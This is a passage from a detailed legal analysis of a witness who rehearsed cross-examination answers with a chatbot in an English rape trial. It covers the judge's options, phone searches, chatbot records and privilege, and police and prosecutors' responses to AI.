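| Recalling the witness | Either side | Whether fairness calls for more questions |
| Showing the jury the documents | Either side | Whether they are relevant, and what the jury may use them for |
| No case to answer | The defence, after the prosecution's evidence | Whether a properly directed jury could convict |
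| Direction to the jury | Either side, or the judge acting alone | What warning the jury needs |

A judge can combine several of these measures. At Lewes the obvious combination was more time, further questions for C, and a warning to the jury.

### More time, or a new jury

A further adjournment, on top of the days spent downloading the phone, would have let the defence investigate the AI documents. The defence could have asked for the conversation that produced them, checked when they were created, and gone back over C's answers in cross-examination.

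The drawback of an adjournment is that jurors forget. They had heard C's answers before the break, and exact wording matters a great deal when deciding whether an answer came from a script. An adjournment also gives the jury no new evidence to compare with C's unless the defence finds some, so it is only useful if that happens.

Starting again with a new jury avoids the first problem. The new jurors learn about the AI documents while they hear C's evidence, instead of after they have formed a view of it, and the defence barrister can plan the cross-examination around the documents. The Court of Appeal's order had much the same result, but months later than if the Recorder had chosen a fresh start himself.

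C has read the suggested answers, even though the new jurors will not have. Telling C not to look at them again would not remove them from C's memory, and C may not know which phrases came from them. C has also now faced the defence barrister's real questions, which are a better guide to the next cross-examination than the 24 questions in the documents.

At a retrial, a witness may have to give evidence again, and the repetition can itself affect their memory. In the 2026 civil case *Jane Alexandra Hodgson v Joyce Hodgson & Anor*, the judge bore in mind a line of decisions, starting with *Gestmin*, about how repeating evidence can reinforce a witness's beliefs and change their recollections.

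C's police interview will be the same recording as before, however. If C watches it before the retrial, as CPS guidance encourages, C will refresh their memory from an account that apparently predates the AI documents.

### Excluding C's evidence

Section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets a judge refuse to admit prosecution evidence because of its effect on the fairness of the trial. The judge looks at all the circumstances, including how the prosecution obtained the evidence, and can exclude it without finding that the police did anything wrong.

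Section 78 would have been difficult to use at Lewes because the jury had already heard C when the AI documents came to light. The section applies to evidence that the prosecution "proposes to rely" on, and the Court of Appeal held in R v Sat-Bhambra (1988) that it no longer applies once the jury has heard the evidence. The judge then has to use older powers, which the Act preserves, either to tell the jury to ignore the evidence or to discharge the jury. At the retrial, the defence can make the application before C's evidence begins.

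It is hard to see what the judge would exclude, though. The interview came before the coaching, if May's information is right, and the answers that may have been coached were replies to the defence's own questions. Keeping the interview but excluding C's live evidence would leave R with nobody to cross-examine, which would be less fair to him than the coaching was. In practice the judge would have to exclude all of C's evidence or none.

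Excluding a coached witness's evidence works better when the prosecution has other witnesses. Suppose two passers-by also saw the robbery of Sam, the invented witness from earlier sections, and Sam first described the robber after a chatbot had helped her work out what to say. A judge could exclude Sam's evidence and let the jury decide the case on the evidence of the passers-by.

Section 78 does not cover defence evidence, so if a defendant had rehearsed with a chatbot, the prosecution would have to rely mainly on questioning him about it in front of the jury. Coltart regards even questions about lawful training as seriously prejudicial to a defendant, so questions about a script would presumably do more damage.

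### No case to answer

R v Galbraith, a 1981 Court of Appeal decision, sets the test for a half-time submission of no case to answer. The judge must stop the case if there is no evidence that the defendant committed the crime, or if the evidence, taken at its highest, is too weak for a properly directed jury to properly convict. But if the strength of the evidence depends on whether a witness is reliable, the judge should normally leave that to the jury.

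C's reliability was the main issue at Lewes, so a submission would probably have failed. Jarvis accepted that C's answers about the AI documents might have given grounds for one. For example, C might have admitted that a central part of the police interview was untrue. An admission that C had borrowed a few phrases in cross-examination would probably not have been enough, because the interview would still have been evidence on which a jury could convict.

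As Whitehouse pointed out, a successful submission of no case to answer would also have halted the trial. But the Recorder would first have had to hear the prosecution's evidence, including anything C said about the documents, and then decide whether enough evidence was left for the case to continue. The stay ended the trial before C had answered any questions about the documents in front of the jury.

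A successful submission leads to the defendant's acquittal, whereas a stay normally leaves the charge without a verdict. The prosecution can appeal against either under section 58.

### Questions about the documents

If C had returned to the witness box, the defence barrister could have asked what C typed, when C first read the suggested answers, how often C practised them, and whether C used any of them in court. C might have had a good explanation. A juror could well sympathise with someone who was frightened of cross-examination and looked for help, and the defence would have had to weigh that risk before asking.

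C might also have refused to answer. English law lets witnesses decline to answer questions that could expose them to prosecution, and the Recorder had already said that coaching could amount to an attempt to pervert the course of justice. He might have had to warn C about this. If C had refused, the jury would have had the documents but little idea of how C came to have them.

A drawback of giving the jury the full documents is that they repeat C's account of the night and include the chatbot's assurance that it is strong and consistent. English courts are generally wary of letting a witness seem more believable just because they have said the same thing before. The judge would have to explain that the chatbot's opinion of C's account is not evidence that the account is true.

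An agreed summary could leave the praise out, but then the jurors would lose some of the exact wording they need to compare. Both sides also have to consent to agreed facts under section 10 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967. The defence at Lewes did not accept that AI had written the documents, but the barristers could still have agreed that the documents were on C's phone, and agreed what they contained and how C had explained them.

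### The direction in Momodou

At the Yarl's Wood trial, the judge told the jurors that he shared both sides' criticism of the officers' training, a step May calls unusual. The Court of Appeal described his directions on the training as "broad-ranging, stinging, criticism". He ended by telling the jurors, "There is no place for witness training in our country", and said that it was unlawful.

According to the Court of Appeal, the same jury convicted Momodou and Limani of violent disorder and acquitted three of their co-defendants of it. The judge directed the acquittal of another five on that charge. One of the five was presumably the defendant whose case the judge withdrew because of the training, but the published details do not identify him.

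The mixed verdicts suggest that the jurors considered each defendant separately, but don't show how much the direction influenced the jurors. They also had evidence that the training could not have affected, whereas C's jury had only the texts. CCTV showed Limani waving detainees towards the trouble, and Momodou had falsely claimed in an interview that he was at prayers and then in his room.

A similar direction at Lewes would need a different tone. The judge in the earlier case was angry with a company and its solicitors, but at Lewes the same words would be aimed at C. Jurors might take them as an invitation to punish C for preparing badly, which has nothing to do with whether R committed rape.

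The judge could give a calmer but still firm direction, telling the jury that nobody may rehearse a witness's evidence and that C may not have known this. The judge could then explain which evidence predated the AI documents and ask the jury to consider whether each important answer in cross-examination was C's own. If the jurors were unsure about an answer, they should be slow to rely on it against R.

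Jurors cannot learn from such a warning how much the documents changed C's evidence. They also have to set aside some of the effect of a confident performance. In *Regina v Salisbury*, Pitchford accepted that a jury might consider a witness's "ease of manner or confidence", but he did not think this would ultimately decide whether the jury believed the witness. He was discussing lawful training, however, and his view would be less reassuring for a witness who had practised the actual answers.

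### Comparing three versions of an answer

Sam's case shows how a jury could compare a witness's answers in court with a chatbot's suggestions. In her recorded police interview, she said, "I saw his face for a moment. There was a street light nearby." The chatbot suggested that she say, "I saw his face clearly under the street light, and I am certain." In court, the defence barrister asks how she can be sure it was him.

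| Sam's answer in court | How it compares | What the jury could infer |
|---|---|---|
| "It was only a moment, but there was a light." | Matches the interview | The chatbot probably did not change this answer |
| "I saw his face clearly under the street light, and I am certain." | Repeats the chatbot | She probably learned it, and the interview is a safer guide |
| "He was right under the lamp and I got a good look." | Gives the chatbot's meaning in other words | She may have absorbed the suggestion, or grown surer for some other reason |
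| "He was close enough to touch." | Appears in neither | The suggested answer was not the source, but the interview does not support it |
| "No, I didn't see him clearly." | Contradicts the chatbot | She is probably relying on her own memory |

The third answer is the hardest to assess. Witnesses often become more certain between the interview and the trial without using AI. The jury might reasonably decide that it cannot tell what caused the change here, and rely on the earlier wording, "for a moment".

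The chatbot might instead have suggested an answer close to what Sam said in the interview. If she then gave that answer in court, all three versions would match, and nobody could tell whether she was remembering or reciting. This would matter less, because the substance of her answer was on record before she used the chatbot.

The comparison does not work if the police never asked about the point. Suppose the barrister asks Sam whether she had been drinking, the interview does not mention alcohol, and the chatbot had suggested "one glass of wine with dinner". If she says exactly that, she may be repeating a learned line, or the chatbot may have taken it from something true that she typed. Her prompts might show which, but without them the jury has no earlier version to check. Some of C's 24 questions may have been about matters the police interview did not cover, but May does not say how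 many.

The timing of the answer also matters. Sam's last answer is good evidence of independence if she gave it before anyone found the chatbot's suggestions. If she gave it afterwards, she might be distancing herself from a document she knows the jury has seen. C gave evidence at the first trial before the discovery, so those answers are probably more useful for judging independence than anything C says at the retrial. If C's evidence changes, the defence barrister can use the record of the first trial to ask why.

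Jurors do not normally get a transcript of what witnesses say in court. The barristers would therefore need to set the three versions side by side in their closing speeches, and the judge would need to quote them accurately when summing up.

### Judges who decide the facts alone

Most civil cases in England have no jury. The judge decides which witnesses to believe and gives written reasons, so the effect of coaching on the decision is easier to see. Two civil judgments from spring 2026 reached quite different conclusions about the extent of the problem.

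*UAB Business Enterprise & Anor v Oneta Limited & Ors* (2026), the High Court's smart glasses case, was a dispute over who owned a property company. Judge Agnello explained that there were few documents from the time, so she had to consider how plausible and consistent the witnesses were and how they performed under cross-examination.

One of the claimants, Laimonas Jakstys, gave evidence through an interpreter and paused for a long time before replying. Legal Futures' *High Court*, a report of the judgment, says that the opposing barrister and the interpreter heard interference from around him. The judge had him take off his glasses. A few questions later, a voice came out of the phone in his jacket. He suggested that ChatGPT was responsible, an explanation the judge said "lacks any credibility". She found that someone had been helping him with his answers, but did not decide who.

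After he gave up the devices, he kept hesitating and asking for questions to be repeated. PetaPixel's *Judge Rejects Evidence Because Man Was Wearing Smart Glasses in Court* (2026) reports that the judge concluded "he simply did not know what his reply should be". She had therefore seen him answer with help and without it. No court can make that comparison with C, because preparation done before the trial cannot be undone.

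Agnello rejected all of Jakstys's evidence partly because of the coaching, but also because he had lied to her about the glasses and other people had clearly prepared his witness statements. C, by contrast, apparently admitted using AI when asked. Agnello also had eleven other witnesses of fact, so she could disregard Jakstys and still decide who owned the company, whereas a jury that disregarded everything C said would have to acquit R.

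In the High Court case *William Quentin Godwin v Jason Peter Godwin* (2026), two brothers disagreed about what should happen to their father's body. One wanted a cremation and the other, Jason, wanted a burial in France. Jason and his former wife had both used ChatGPT on their witness statements. Judge Klein recorded their explanation that it had helped with grammar, spelling and "presentation" without adding, removing or rearranging any words. He could not check this because they had not given him their first drafts.

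The statements called ChatGPT a "digital assistant". Klein thought this an odd phrase to use in spoken English, and could not rule out that ChatGPT had supplied it or that Jason was trying to obscure his use of AI. He decided to treat both witnesses' evidence cautiously. He was cautious about the former wife's evidence because of ChatGPT, but he already had other reasons to be cautious about Jason, who had made unfounded claims to his frail father in a recorded phone call.

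Caution was a fairly mild response. Klein gave no weight to the statement of another witness who, as far as anyone knew, had not used ChatGPT but had failed to come to court for cross-examination. He evidently thought it was worse if the other side could not question a witness than if the witness had had help with the wording. C had answered questions in court and could have answered more.

*Godwin v Godwin* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, still finds Klein too strict. It calls the reduced weight "somewhat draconian", since nobody had really suggested that ChatGPT invented any facts, and asks how ChatGPT's help differed from a lawyer's. That is a fair question about spelling and grammar, but it is less persuasive where nobody can see what the software changed, and it was up to the witnesses to produce the missing drafts. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist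 with Witness Statements* says courts may struggle to identify AI use at all without an admission or a clear record. Klein had only the admission, while the court at Lewes had both C's admission and the documents.

Klein could be cautious about one witness, disregard another, and explain both decisions in a few paragraphs that an appeal court could check. Jurors can make the same distinctions, but they announce only a verdict, and it is a criminal offence for them to reveal their deliberations. Whatever the verdict at the retrial, nobody outside the jury room will know how the jury assessed the AI documents.

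## Phone searches and chatbot records as evidence

The AI documents were found only because the Recorder ordered a full download of C's phone. English law does not normally allow such a wide search of a complainant's phone, and the appeal judges were uneasy about this one. They warned that complainants who use AI may face wider searches in future.

### When the police may search a complainant's phone

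May took the test from R v Bater-James, a 2020 Court of Appeal decision about the phones of complainants and other witnesses. Before searching a phone, the police need a reasonable line of enquiry, which is a question about the case that the phone could help to answer, such as whether the complainant and the defendant exchanged messages the next morning. Merely hoping to find something damaging is not enough, and any search must be proportionate.

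Under Bater-James, a prosecution does not automatically end if a witness refuses access or deletes something relevant. The judge has to ask whether the trial can deal with the missing material, for example through cross-examination and a direction to the jury. Much the same question decided R v FGD.

Since November 2022, section 37 of the *Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022* has also given the police a specific power to extract information from a phone if its user hands it over voluntarily and agrees to the extraction. The officer must reasonably believe that the phone holds information relevant to a reasonable line of enquiry, and must be satisfied that extracting it is necessary and proportionate. If the search might also pick up unrelated information, as nearly any phone search might, the officer must first consider whether another method would avoid that.

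The officer must tell the user in writing what information the police want, why they want it and what they will do with it. The officer must also state in the notice that the user may refuse, and that refusing will not by itself end the investigation. According to the College of Policing's *Extraction of information from electronic devices*, a second, "sanctioning" officer approves the notice.

However, a complainant who later changes their mind cannot always undo the effects of agreeing. The Home Office's *Extraction of information from electronic devices* (2022), the statutory code that officers must take into account, notes that police have to show prosecutors any extracted material that could help the defence.

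The code tells officers to consider the suspect's phone first, and to think about taking screenshots if they need only a few messages. They should extract data from anyone else's device only as a last resort. The code says it is "highly unlikely" that extracting and reviewing everything on a phone will be proportionate in most cases. Officers should narrow the search where they can, using keywords or a range of dates.

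The Act does not affect the police's other powers, including powers to seize a phone without agreement. But the code advises against compelling victims and witnesses, and says that obtaining sensitive information from their devices without agreement should be rare.

### Why the Lewes order went further

The defence had challenged C about where they were at a particular time one evening. A search aimed at that question might have covered location data, photographs and messages from that evening, and the cloud storage where C apparently found the screenshots. The defence had good reason to want more than the screenshots C had chosen, which justified asking for the complete records of the evening but not for everything on the phone.

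The appeal judges asked why the order had been so wide. They were told that there was already concern about how well the police had investigated this kind of material, and that C's last-minute, apparently piecemeal selection had added to that concern.

Poor police work could justify a search going beyond one evening. If officers had never looked properly for messages between C and R, or for what C told friends about the night, the defence could reasonably ask for those too. But May does not say what the police had missed, and an inadequate search is a reason to do that search properly, not to search everything.

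The judges said they had "some concern" about the "broad and intrusive scope" of the order, but they did not hold it unlawful because neither side had challenged it.

The order looks excessive by the standards of the Home Office code, but the code is written for police and other investigators rather than judges, and gives no guidance on compulsory searches. May does not say which legal power the Recorder used or whether C agreed to hand over the phone. Even if C agreed, refusing would have been difficult in the middle of a trial that depended on their evidence.

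The judges also acknowledged that the download had produced "highly relevant documents" bearing on the reliability of C's answers in cross-examination. This is in tension with their concern about the order. A search limited to the dates around the alleged rape would have missed the AI documents, which C apparently obtained years later. A keyword search of the whole phone for R's name might have found them, but only by chance, since nobody was looking for AI.

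A judge has to decide whether a search is proportionate before anyone knows what it will find, so the discovery cannot justify the order. But a narrower order could have disadvantaged R by missing this material, because the jury would then probably have reached a verdict on C's evidence without learning how C had prepared.

### AI use as a reason for a wider search

May warned that a complainant's use of AI may "open up further lines of enquiry" and lead to a more intrusive examination of their online activity than the case would otherwise have needed. A complainant who asks a chatbot to help them prepare may describe the alleged offence to it, which creates another account to compare with the police interview. If the police learn of this account, reading it will usually be a reasonable line of enquiry, as it would be if the complainant had emailed a similar account to a friend.

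Knowing that a complainant has discussed the case with a chatbot is a reason to look for those conversations, but not to search the rest of the phone. The police also cannot search a phone simply because many people now use chatbots. Under the code, a reasonable belief that a phone holds relevant information needs to rest on more than "mere suspicion or speculation".

Even a search limited to chatbot conversations can be very intrusive, because people may tell chatbots private things. The introduction to C's documents reads like part of a continuing and fairly personal exchange. A complainant might ask about panic attacks, medication, a family argument and the trial in a single conversation, and an officer would have to read some of the private parts to find the relevant ones.

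Law firms expect similar disputes in civil cases. CMS's *Generative AI, LLMs and AI notetakers* predicts that parties will increasingly demand to know how their opponents used AI and what prompts they entered. Reed Smith advise lawyers to warn witnesses that undisclosed or improper use of AI may lead to intrusive disclosure orders.

### Privacy and the defence's need to know

Concern that phone searches discourage complainants predates R v FGD. In a 2022 ministerial statement to Parliament about phone searches in general, *Public consultation on the code of practice for the extraction of information*, the UK government said that fear of intrusive demands for information can deter victims from reporting crimes or continuing to support an investigation.

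The Lewes case gives complainants a new reason for that fear. C produced screenshots to answer a question from the defence, and this led to a search of the whole phone. Another complainant who hears about this might withhold useful evidence, decide not to go to court, or delete their chatbot history and then look dishonest when the deletion is discovered. It is not known whether the case has had any of these effects.

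Defendants also have a serious interest in these records. According to the law firm Saunders, the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, studied 119 applications made between 2019 and 2021 by men convicted of at least one rape. In just over half, the applicant relied on digital communications, arguing that data from the complainant's phone or laptop would have undermined the complainant's credibility or shown that he was innocent.

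That research also covers phone evidence in general, not AI specifically. It counts the arguments convicted men made without measuring how often they were right, so it cannot show how many complainants' phones contain evidence that would change a verdict. The title of Saunders' article refers to "digging for digital dirt" and to misconceptions about rape victims, which suggests that the firm did not see the figures as a simple argument for more searches.

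The defence argument is stronger on the facts at Lewes, where the case depended on whether the jury believed C. Without the documents, R's barrister could have asked C whether they had rehearsed, but he would have had no reason to suspect it and nothing to check the answer against.

*Evidence in sexual offence prosecutions* (2025) summarises proposals by the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform. It considers both the defendant's right to a fair trial and the complainant's right to respect for their private life. Under the Home Office code, the right to a fair trial is absolute, whereas the state may interfere with privacy where the law allows it and it is necessary. If a trial could be fair only after someone had read C's entire phone, the right to a fair trial would have to take priority over C's privacy.

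A broad search will rarely be necessary, because a narrower one is usually possible. If there is reason to think a complainant has used AI to prepare, an officer could ask them and request only the conversations about the case. That would give the defence most of what it needs. The approach depends on the complainant answering honestly and fully, but C apparently admitted using AI as soon as someone asked.

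### What a chatbot record contains

The download of C's phone produced two documents and, as far as May records, none of C's prompts. A full record of a person's chatbot use would contain much more.

| Part of the record | What it could show | Where it may be |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | What the witness asked for, and which facts they supplied | The user's chatbot account |
| Replies | Questions, suggested answers, praise or corrections | The user's chatbot account |
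| Uploaded files | Whether the chatbot had a police statement or other case papers | The account, with the originals on a phone or computer |
| Saved documents | Which replies the witness chose to keep | A phone, cloud storage or email |
| Account history | When each conversation took place, and whether there were others | The company's servers |

The prompts can change the meaning of a reply. For example, the chatbot suggested that Sam, the invented robbery witness, say she saw the robber's face "clearly under the street light". Without the prompts, it looks as if software improved her evidence. But if Sam had typed, "I did see him clearly. I only told the police it was a moment because I was shaking," the word "clearly" would be hers. The defence could still ask why she had changed her account, but it would be wrong to say that the chatbot had changed it for her.

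Prompts can also make a document look worse. In R v Gibson, where a police officer wrote the victim's statement with Copilot, the Court of Appeal thought the statement read like advocacy. Dolan and Hill report that the officer's prompt quoted the sentencing guideline and asked for a statement that would put the offence in the category for higher harm, which nobody could have been sure of from the statement alone.

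C's prompts could therefore help either side at the retrial.

A phone download can miss the prompts for ordinary reasons. Chatbot apps often keep conversations on the company's servers and load them when the user opens the app, so there may be little on the phone to extract. The user may have typed the prompts on a laptop, or deleted the conversation after copying the useful part elsewhere. May does not say whether anyone asked C to log in to the account.

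Section 37 covers only information stored on a device. If a chatbot conversation exists only on a company's servers, the police need another legal power or the complainant's help. It is probably simplest for the complainant to open the account and show or export the relevant conversations. The company may keep a copy of a deleted conversation for some time.

Some litigants in the United States have sought chatbot records directly from the company that holds them. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* describes a business dispute in which Alpha Tech Lending demanded that OpenAI hand over a former company president's prompts and uploads, along with ChatGPT's replies. The judge blocked the demand because American law protects material prepared for litigation, and the plaintiffs said they would appeal. The ruling has no force in England, but the case shows that a user's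 own devices are not the only possible source of chatbot records.

### Is a chatbot conversation in the public domain?

May's second warning to complainants was about privacy. She said that using AI may put their personal information "into the public domain, in open AI", in a way they never anticipated. By "open AI" she probably meant publicly available chatbots, not the company OpenAI. She cited no authority for the warning.

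The nearest English ruling is the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), which lawyers usually call Munir. ("UK" is an anonymised person, not the country.) It concerned immigration lawyers who had used AI and cited non-existent cases to the tribunal. The judges said that uploading confidential documents to an "open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places the information "on the internet in the public domain", breaching the client's confidentiality and waiving legal privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer secret. The Law Gazette reports that the judges contrasted such tools with closed systems, such as private versions of Microsoft Copilot.

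This description of the technology is wrong in at least one respect. Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* points out that ChatGPT is a proprietary service that a company hosts, not open-source software. The mistake could mislead people about privacy, because an open-source model can run on someone's own laptop without sending data to anyone.

A stranger normally can't look up what someone else has typed into ChatGPT. Slaughter and May give a better reason for concern, which is that these tools store what users type and train their models on it. The user has given private information to a company and lost some control over it, but that is not the same as publishing it. *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, an article by the barrister Fields, similarly argues that what happens to an uploaded document should change how lawyers read Munir.

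The chatbot's name does not settle the matter either. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that many companies offer public and business versions of the same tool, with very different terms for handling data.

Munir is also a fairly weak authority on this point. Osborne Clarke describe it as the first direct comment by an English court or tribunal on how AI tools affect privilege, but it came in a case about lawyers' professional conduct. The Court of Appeal does not have to follow the Upper Tribunal.

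However, senior judges have been similarly cautious. Official guidance from October 2025, which CMS quotes, tells judges to treat all public AI tools as "capable of making public anything entered into them". That is sensible advice about what to type, but it does not show that everything typed becomes public.

The Chancellor of the High Court took a more careful view in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026), a speech given six weeks before the judgment in R v FGD. The Chancellor said that, on the current approach, conversations with public AI systems "do not appear to be confidential". The Chancellor added that there might be "more to be said" about what happens to the information, but that for now nobody should assume it stays confidential.

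### Whether privilege could protect it

The Chancellor had asked the public version of ChatGPT whether one could sue a builder for breaking a window. ChatGPT set out the law and offered a more precise view if given more details, much as a solicitor might with a new client. If a solicitor had given those answers, privilege would have covered the whole exchange.

Legal advice privilege probably does not cover a conversation in which someone asks a chatbot for legal advice. In Prudential (2013), the Supreme Court refused to extend the privilege to advice from accountants, and anyone arguing that it should cover chatbots would face the same difficulties. They would also have to show that the conversation was confidential.

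American courts have disagreed about similar questions. In United States v Heppner, a New York judge held that privilege did not protect a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In another case, described in the International Bar Association's *In initial rulings, US federal courts split*, the judge held that giving information to ChatGPT was not the same as giving it to an opponent, because such programs "are tools, not persons". DAC Beachcroft note that Heppner does not bind English courts.

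None of this would have helped C much. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the AI documents contained advice from a lawyer. Even if the conversation was confidential, confidentiality alone would not have kept it out of the trial. The defence sometimes receives diaries and medical records, which are also confidential.

Privilege could matter to a complainant who has their own solicitor. If they paste the solicitor's letter into a public chatbot and ask what it means, the defence might rely on Munir to argue that the letter is no longer privileged. A court would then have to decide whether the tribunal in Munir was right.

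C lost privacy through the phone search. There is no sign that any stranger found the AI documents through the chatbot. The lawyers and the Recorder read them, the appeal judges considered them, and the message asking C to have someone with them that day is now part of a published judgment. A more private chatbot would not have prevented this once the documents were on C's phone.

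## What police, prosecutors and criminal rule-makers have done about AI

The appeal judges ended their judgment in R v FGD by suggesting to the CPS, the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates police forces, and the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the procedure rules for the criminal courts, that the criminal justice system should look at how people use AI. The best-documented steps on AI in 2026 cover how police officers and prosecutors may use it themselves. They do not cover a witness who uses it to prepare at home, as C apparently did.

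### What the court asked for

May wrote that the three bodies "may wish to consider how to address and regulate" AI in criminal proceedings, to the extent that they were not already doing so. She set no deadline and proposed no rule. The Law Gazette reported that the judges had "called for" action, which is a little stronger than what they wrote.

A firmer request would have been hard to justify, because the appeal concerned one halted trial and the judges did not know what C had typed or how many other witnesses were preparing with AI. May did mention the Civil Justice Council, which had just finished consulting on openness about AI in civil cases.

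Her prediction that the case was "unlikely to be an isolated example" seems to rest on how common AI has become. She noted that people use it to answer everyday questions, apply for jobs, prepare for interviews and research the law. Preparing for cross-examination is similar to preparing for a job interview, so C is probably not the only witness to have used AI for this.

The closest thing to a count of court cases affected by AI problems comes from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which searched published judgments. According to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026), which summarises a Guardian story of 26 November, undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools had affected at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026. The problems included AI-generated witness statements, invented case law and non-existent statutes. The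 Ministry of Justice responded that it was taking steps to keep any use of technology in the courts safe and controlled, according to the Ukrainian legal newspaper *Zakon i Biznes*, which summarised the same story.

A search like this would miss most coached witnesses in criminal trials, because juries give no reasons and Crown Court trials rarely produce a published judgment. Without the prosecution's appeal, the Lewes trial would probably have left no public record.

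### The pause on AI-drafted court statements

The police had started to restrict one use of AI before R v FGD became public. In early June 2026 the Financial Times reported that several forces had begun using commercial AI tools for court statements and other criminal justice work before anyone had fully assessed the tools. Alex Murray, head of PoliceAI, a new national centre, told the newspaper he had intervened in some cases to stop the rollout. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, which summarises the report, quotes him as saying, "We need to slow it down a bit". He wanted any technology used in criminal justice to be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt".

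The pause in police use of AI was almost certainly not a response to R v FGD, because the appeal judgment is dated 4 June and the press did not report it until late July. The dates are easy to confuse because the pause was covered again when the case was already in the news. In Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), published on 25 August, the computing lecturer Simon Thorne described the pause without saying when it began.

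It is also unclear how widely the pause applied. IBTimes UK says forces across England and Wales "have been ordered to halt" AI use in court statements, but Murray spoke only of intervening in some cases. He may not have had the power to order anything, so his instruction was perhaps closer to firm advice. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) says that each chief officer decides when and how their own force uses AI, and that PoliceAI will not judge whether using a particular tool is ethical.

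Murray had previously led the NPCC's work on AI and published a strategy and guidance for forces, including an "AI Adoption Playbook". The NPCC was therefore already dealing with at least police use of AI when May made her suggestion.

The pause matters to cases like C's even if AI tools never invent anything. A jury can best test a coached answer by comparing it with an earlier account that AI has not changed. C's earlier account was on video, but many witnesses to other crimes give a written statement, which a police officer often writes for them. If the officer who interviewed Sam, the hypothetical robbery witness, had used an AI tool to draft her statement, the draft might have left out the words "for a moment". If Sam had signed it without noticing, the jury would have no reliable early account to compare with her answers in court.

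The government nevertheless wants the police to use more AI in preparing cases. According to the factsheet, PoliceAI's first-year priorities include assistants for case files and disclosure, and the government also sees potential in using AI to transcribe witness statements. Thorne reports that pilots of the case-file tools were due to begin in 2026 and that a national rollout was planned for 2027. PoliceAI will also keep a public register of the AI tools that forces use and run a team whose work includes protecting the courts from false evidence made with AI.

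### The invented match and the Derbyshire investigations

The best-known police error with AI came in 2025, when West Midlands Police were preparing material on a proposal to ban supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa that November. Police Professional reports that the force used information from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, that referred to disorder at an earlier match that had never taken place.

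Looking up the fixture could have exposed this mistake. Murray told the Financial Times that every force had a policy of checking everything Copilot produced. Such a policy should catch an invented match if officers follow it, but it is less useful against a statement that gets every fact right and the emphasis wrong.

The allegations in Derbyshire are more serious but unproven. In June 2026 Derbyshire Constabulary said it had opened a criminal investigation into whether an officer had perverted the course of justice by using AI to create evidential material "in a number of cases". Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported on 15 June that the force had removed the officer from frontline duties and that there had been no arrests.

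Thorne's August article adds that the officer is a detective, now suspended, who allegedly told a chatbot to produce case paperwork intended to influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions are under review as a result. The review does not mean that any of them is unsafe, and the detective had not been charged when the article appeared.

TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026), which relies on the BBC, reports that in a second investigation, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police watchdog, is investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for alleged gross misconduct. The detective allegedly used Copilot to form policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations, and allegedly entered sensitive case information. Derbyshire police had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as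 drafting reports, on condition that officers entered no operational, sensitive or personal data. The watchdog has made no finding.

These are probably two different officers. The Greek edition of HuffPost noted in August that another incident had preceded the watchdog's case, and *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records*, a short unsigned summary, says the other case involved a different officer. The summary is a weak source for a distinction that matters to both officers.

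### What the national training tells officers

On 25 August 2026 the College of Policing, the police's professional body, announced an online course on Copilot for officers and staff in England and Wales. Its *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) says the course takes about ten minutes and teaches the slogan "Use. Check. Own." Users remain accountable for anything Copilot writes for them.

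The course also bars officers from using Copilot to write, check or edit anything that will become part of the evidence, unless the people who oversee the force's use of AI have specifically approved it. This covers tidying a witness's statement as well as writing one from scratch. The restriction is much stricter than a duty to check the output, and it would have protected Sam's "for a moment" unless someone had approved the tool her officer used.

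The exception matters because PoliceAI is developing tools for use on case files. An approved tool could do what officers are by default barred from doing with Copilot, so the value of the restriction depends on how carefully the approving body tests whether a tool drops or changes wording.

### Prosecutors and the Rule Committee

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) was a party to the appeal, so it knew about May's suggestion as soon as she made it. Its new *Director's Guidance on Charging, seventh edition* (2026) came into force on 17 November. It applies to prosecutors and to investigators who want early advice or a charging decision, and covers the material that investigators have to supply. The paperwork in the Derbyshire criminal investigation was allegedly meant to influence charging decisions. The guidance is not written for witnesses, so it is unlikely to include advice on how to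 prepare for court.

The CPS has itself had trouble with AI. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) describes R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions, a High Court judgment of 29 October about a boy who was 11 at the time of an alleged offence. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor reviewed the decision to charge him and continued the prosecution. Her written record cited a Court of Appeal decision three times, but the boy's lawyers found that no such decision existed.

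The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", but ruled that the error had not affected the outcome. The Guardian understood that the false citation came from an AI-generated answer to an internet search. If so, a trained prosecutor relied on the same kind of AI text that witnesses see when they search for help with court.

The police and the CPS would be well placed to pass May's advice on to witnesses. An officer could give it after recording a complainant's interview, and the CPS could repeat it in the pre-trial meeting it offers to adult rape complainants. The meeting is probably the more useful occasion, because C apparently turned to AI years after the interview and might have forgotten any warning from the police by then.

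The Rule Committee had apparently not changed the rules on witness statements by mid-November. On 17 November, the barristers Dolan and Hill suggested "a quick change" that would require people who sign a statement of truth to confirm that AI did not produce it. They are unlikely to have proposed this if criminal witnesses already had to do it. They also reported that some coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, had written their own directions on AI-generated submissions.

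A declaration on written statements would not have revealed C's preparation, because the jury heard C in a recorded interview and in person. The Committee would need a rule about preparation to cover a witness like C, such as one requiring the side calling a witness to ask whether they had used AI to practise. The defence would then learn the answer in good time, instead of from a phone download in the middle of a trial.

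### R v Gibson

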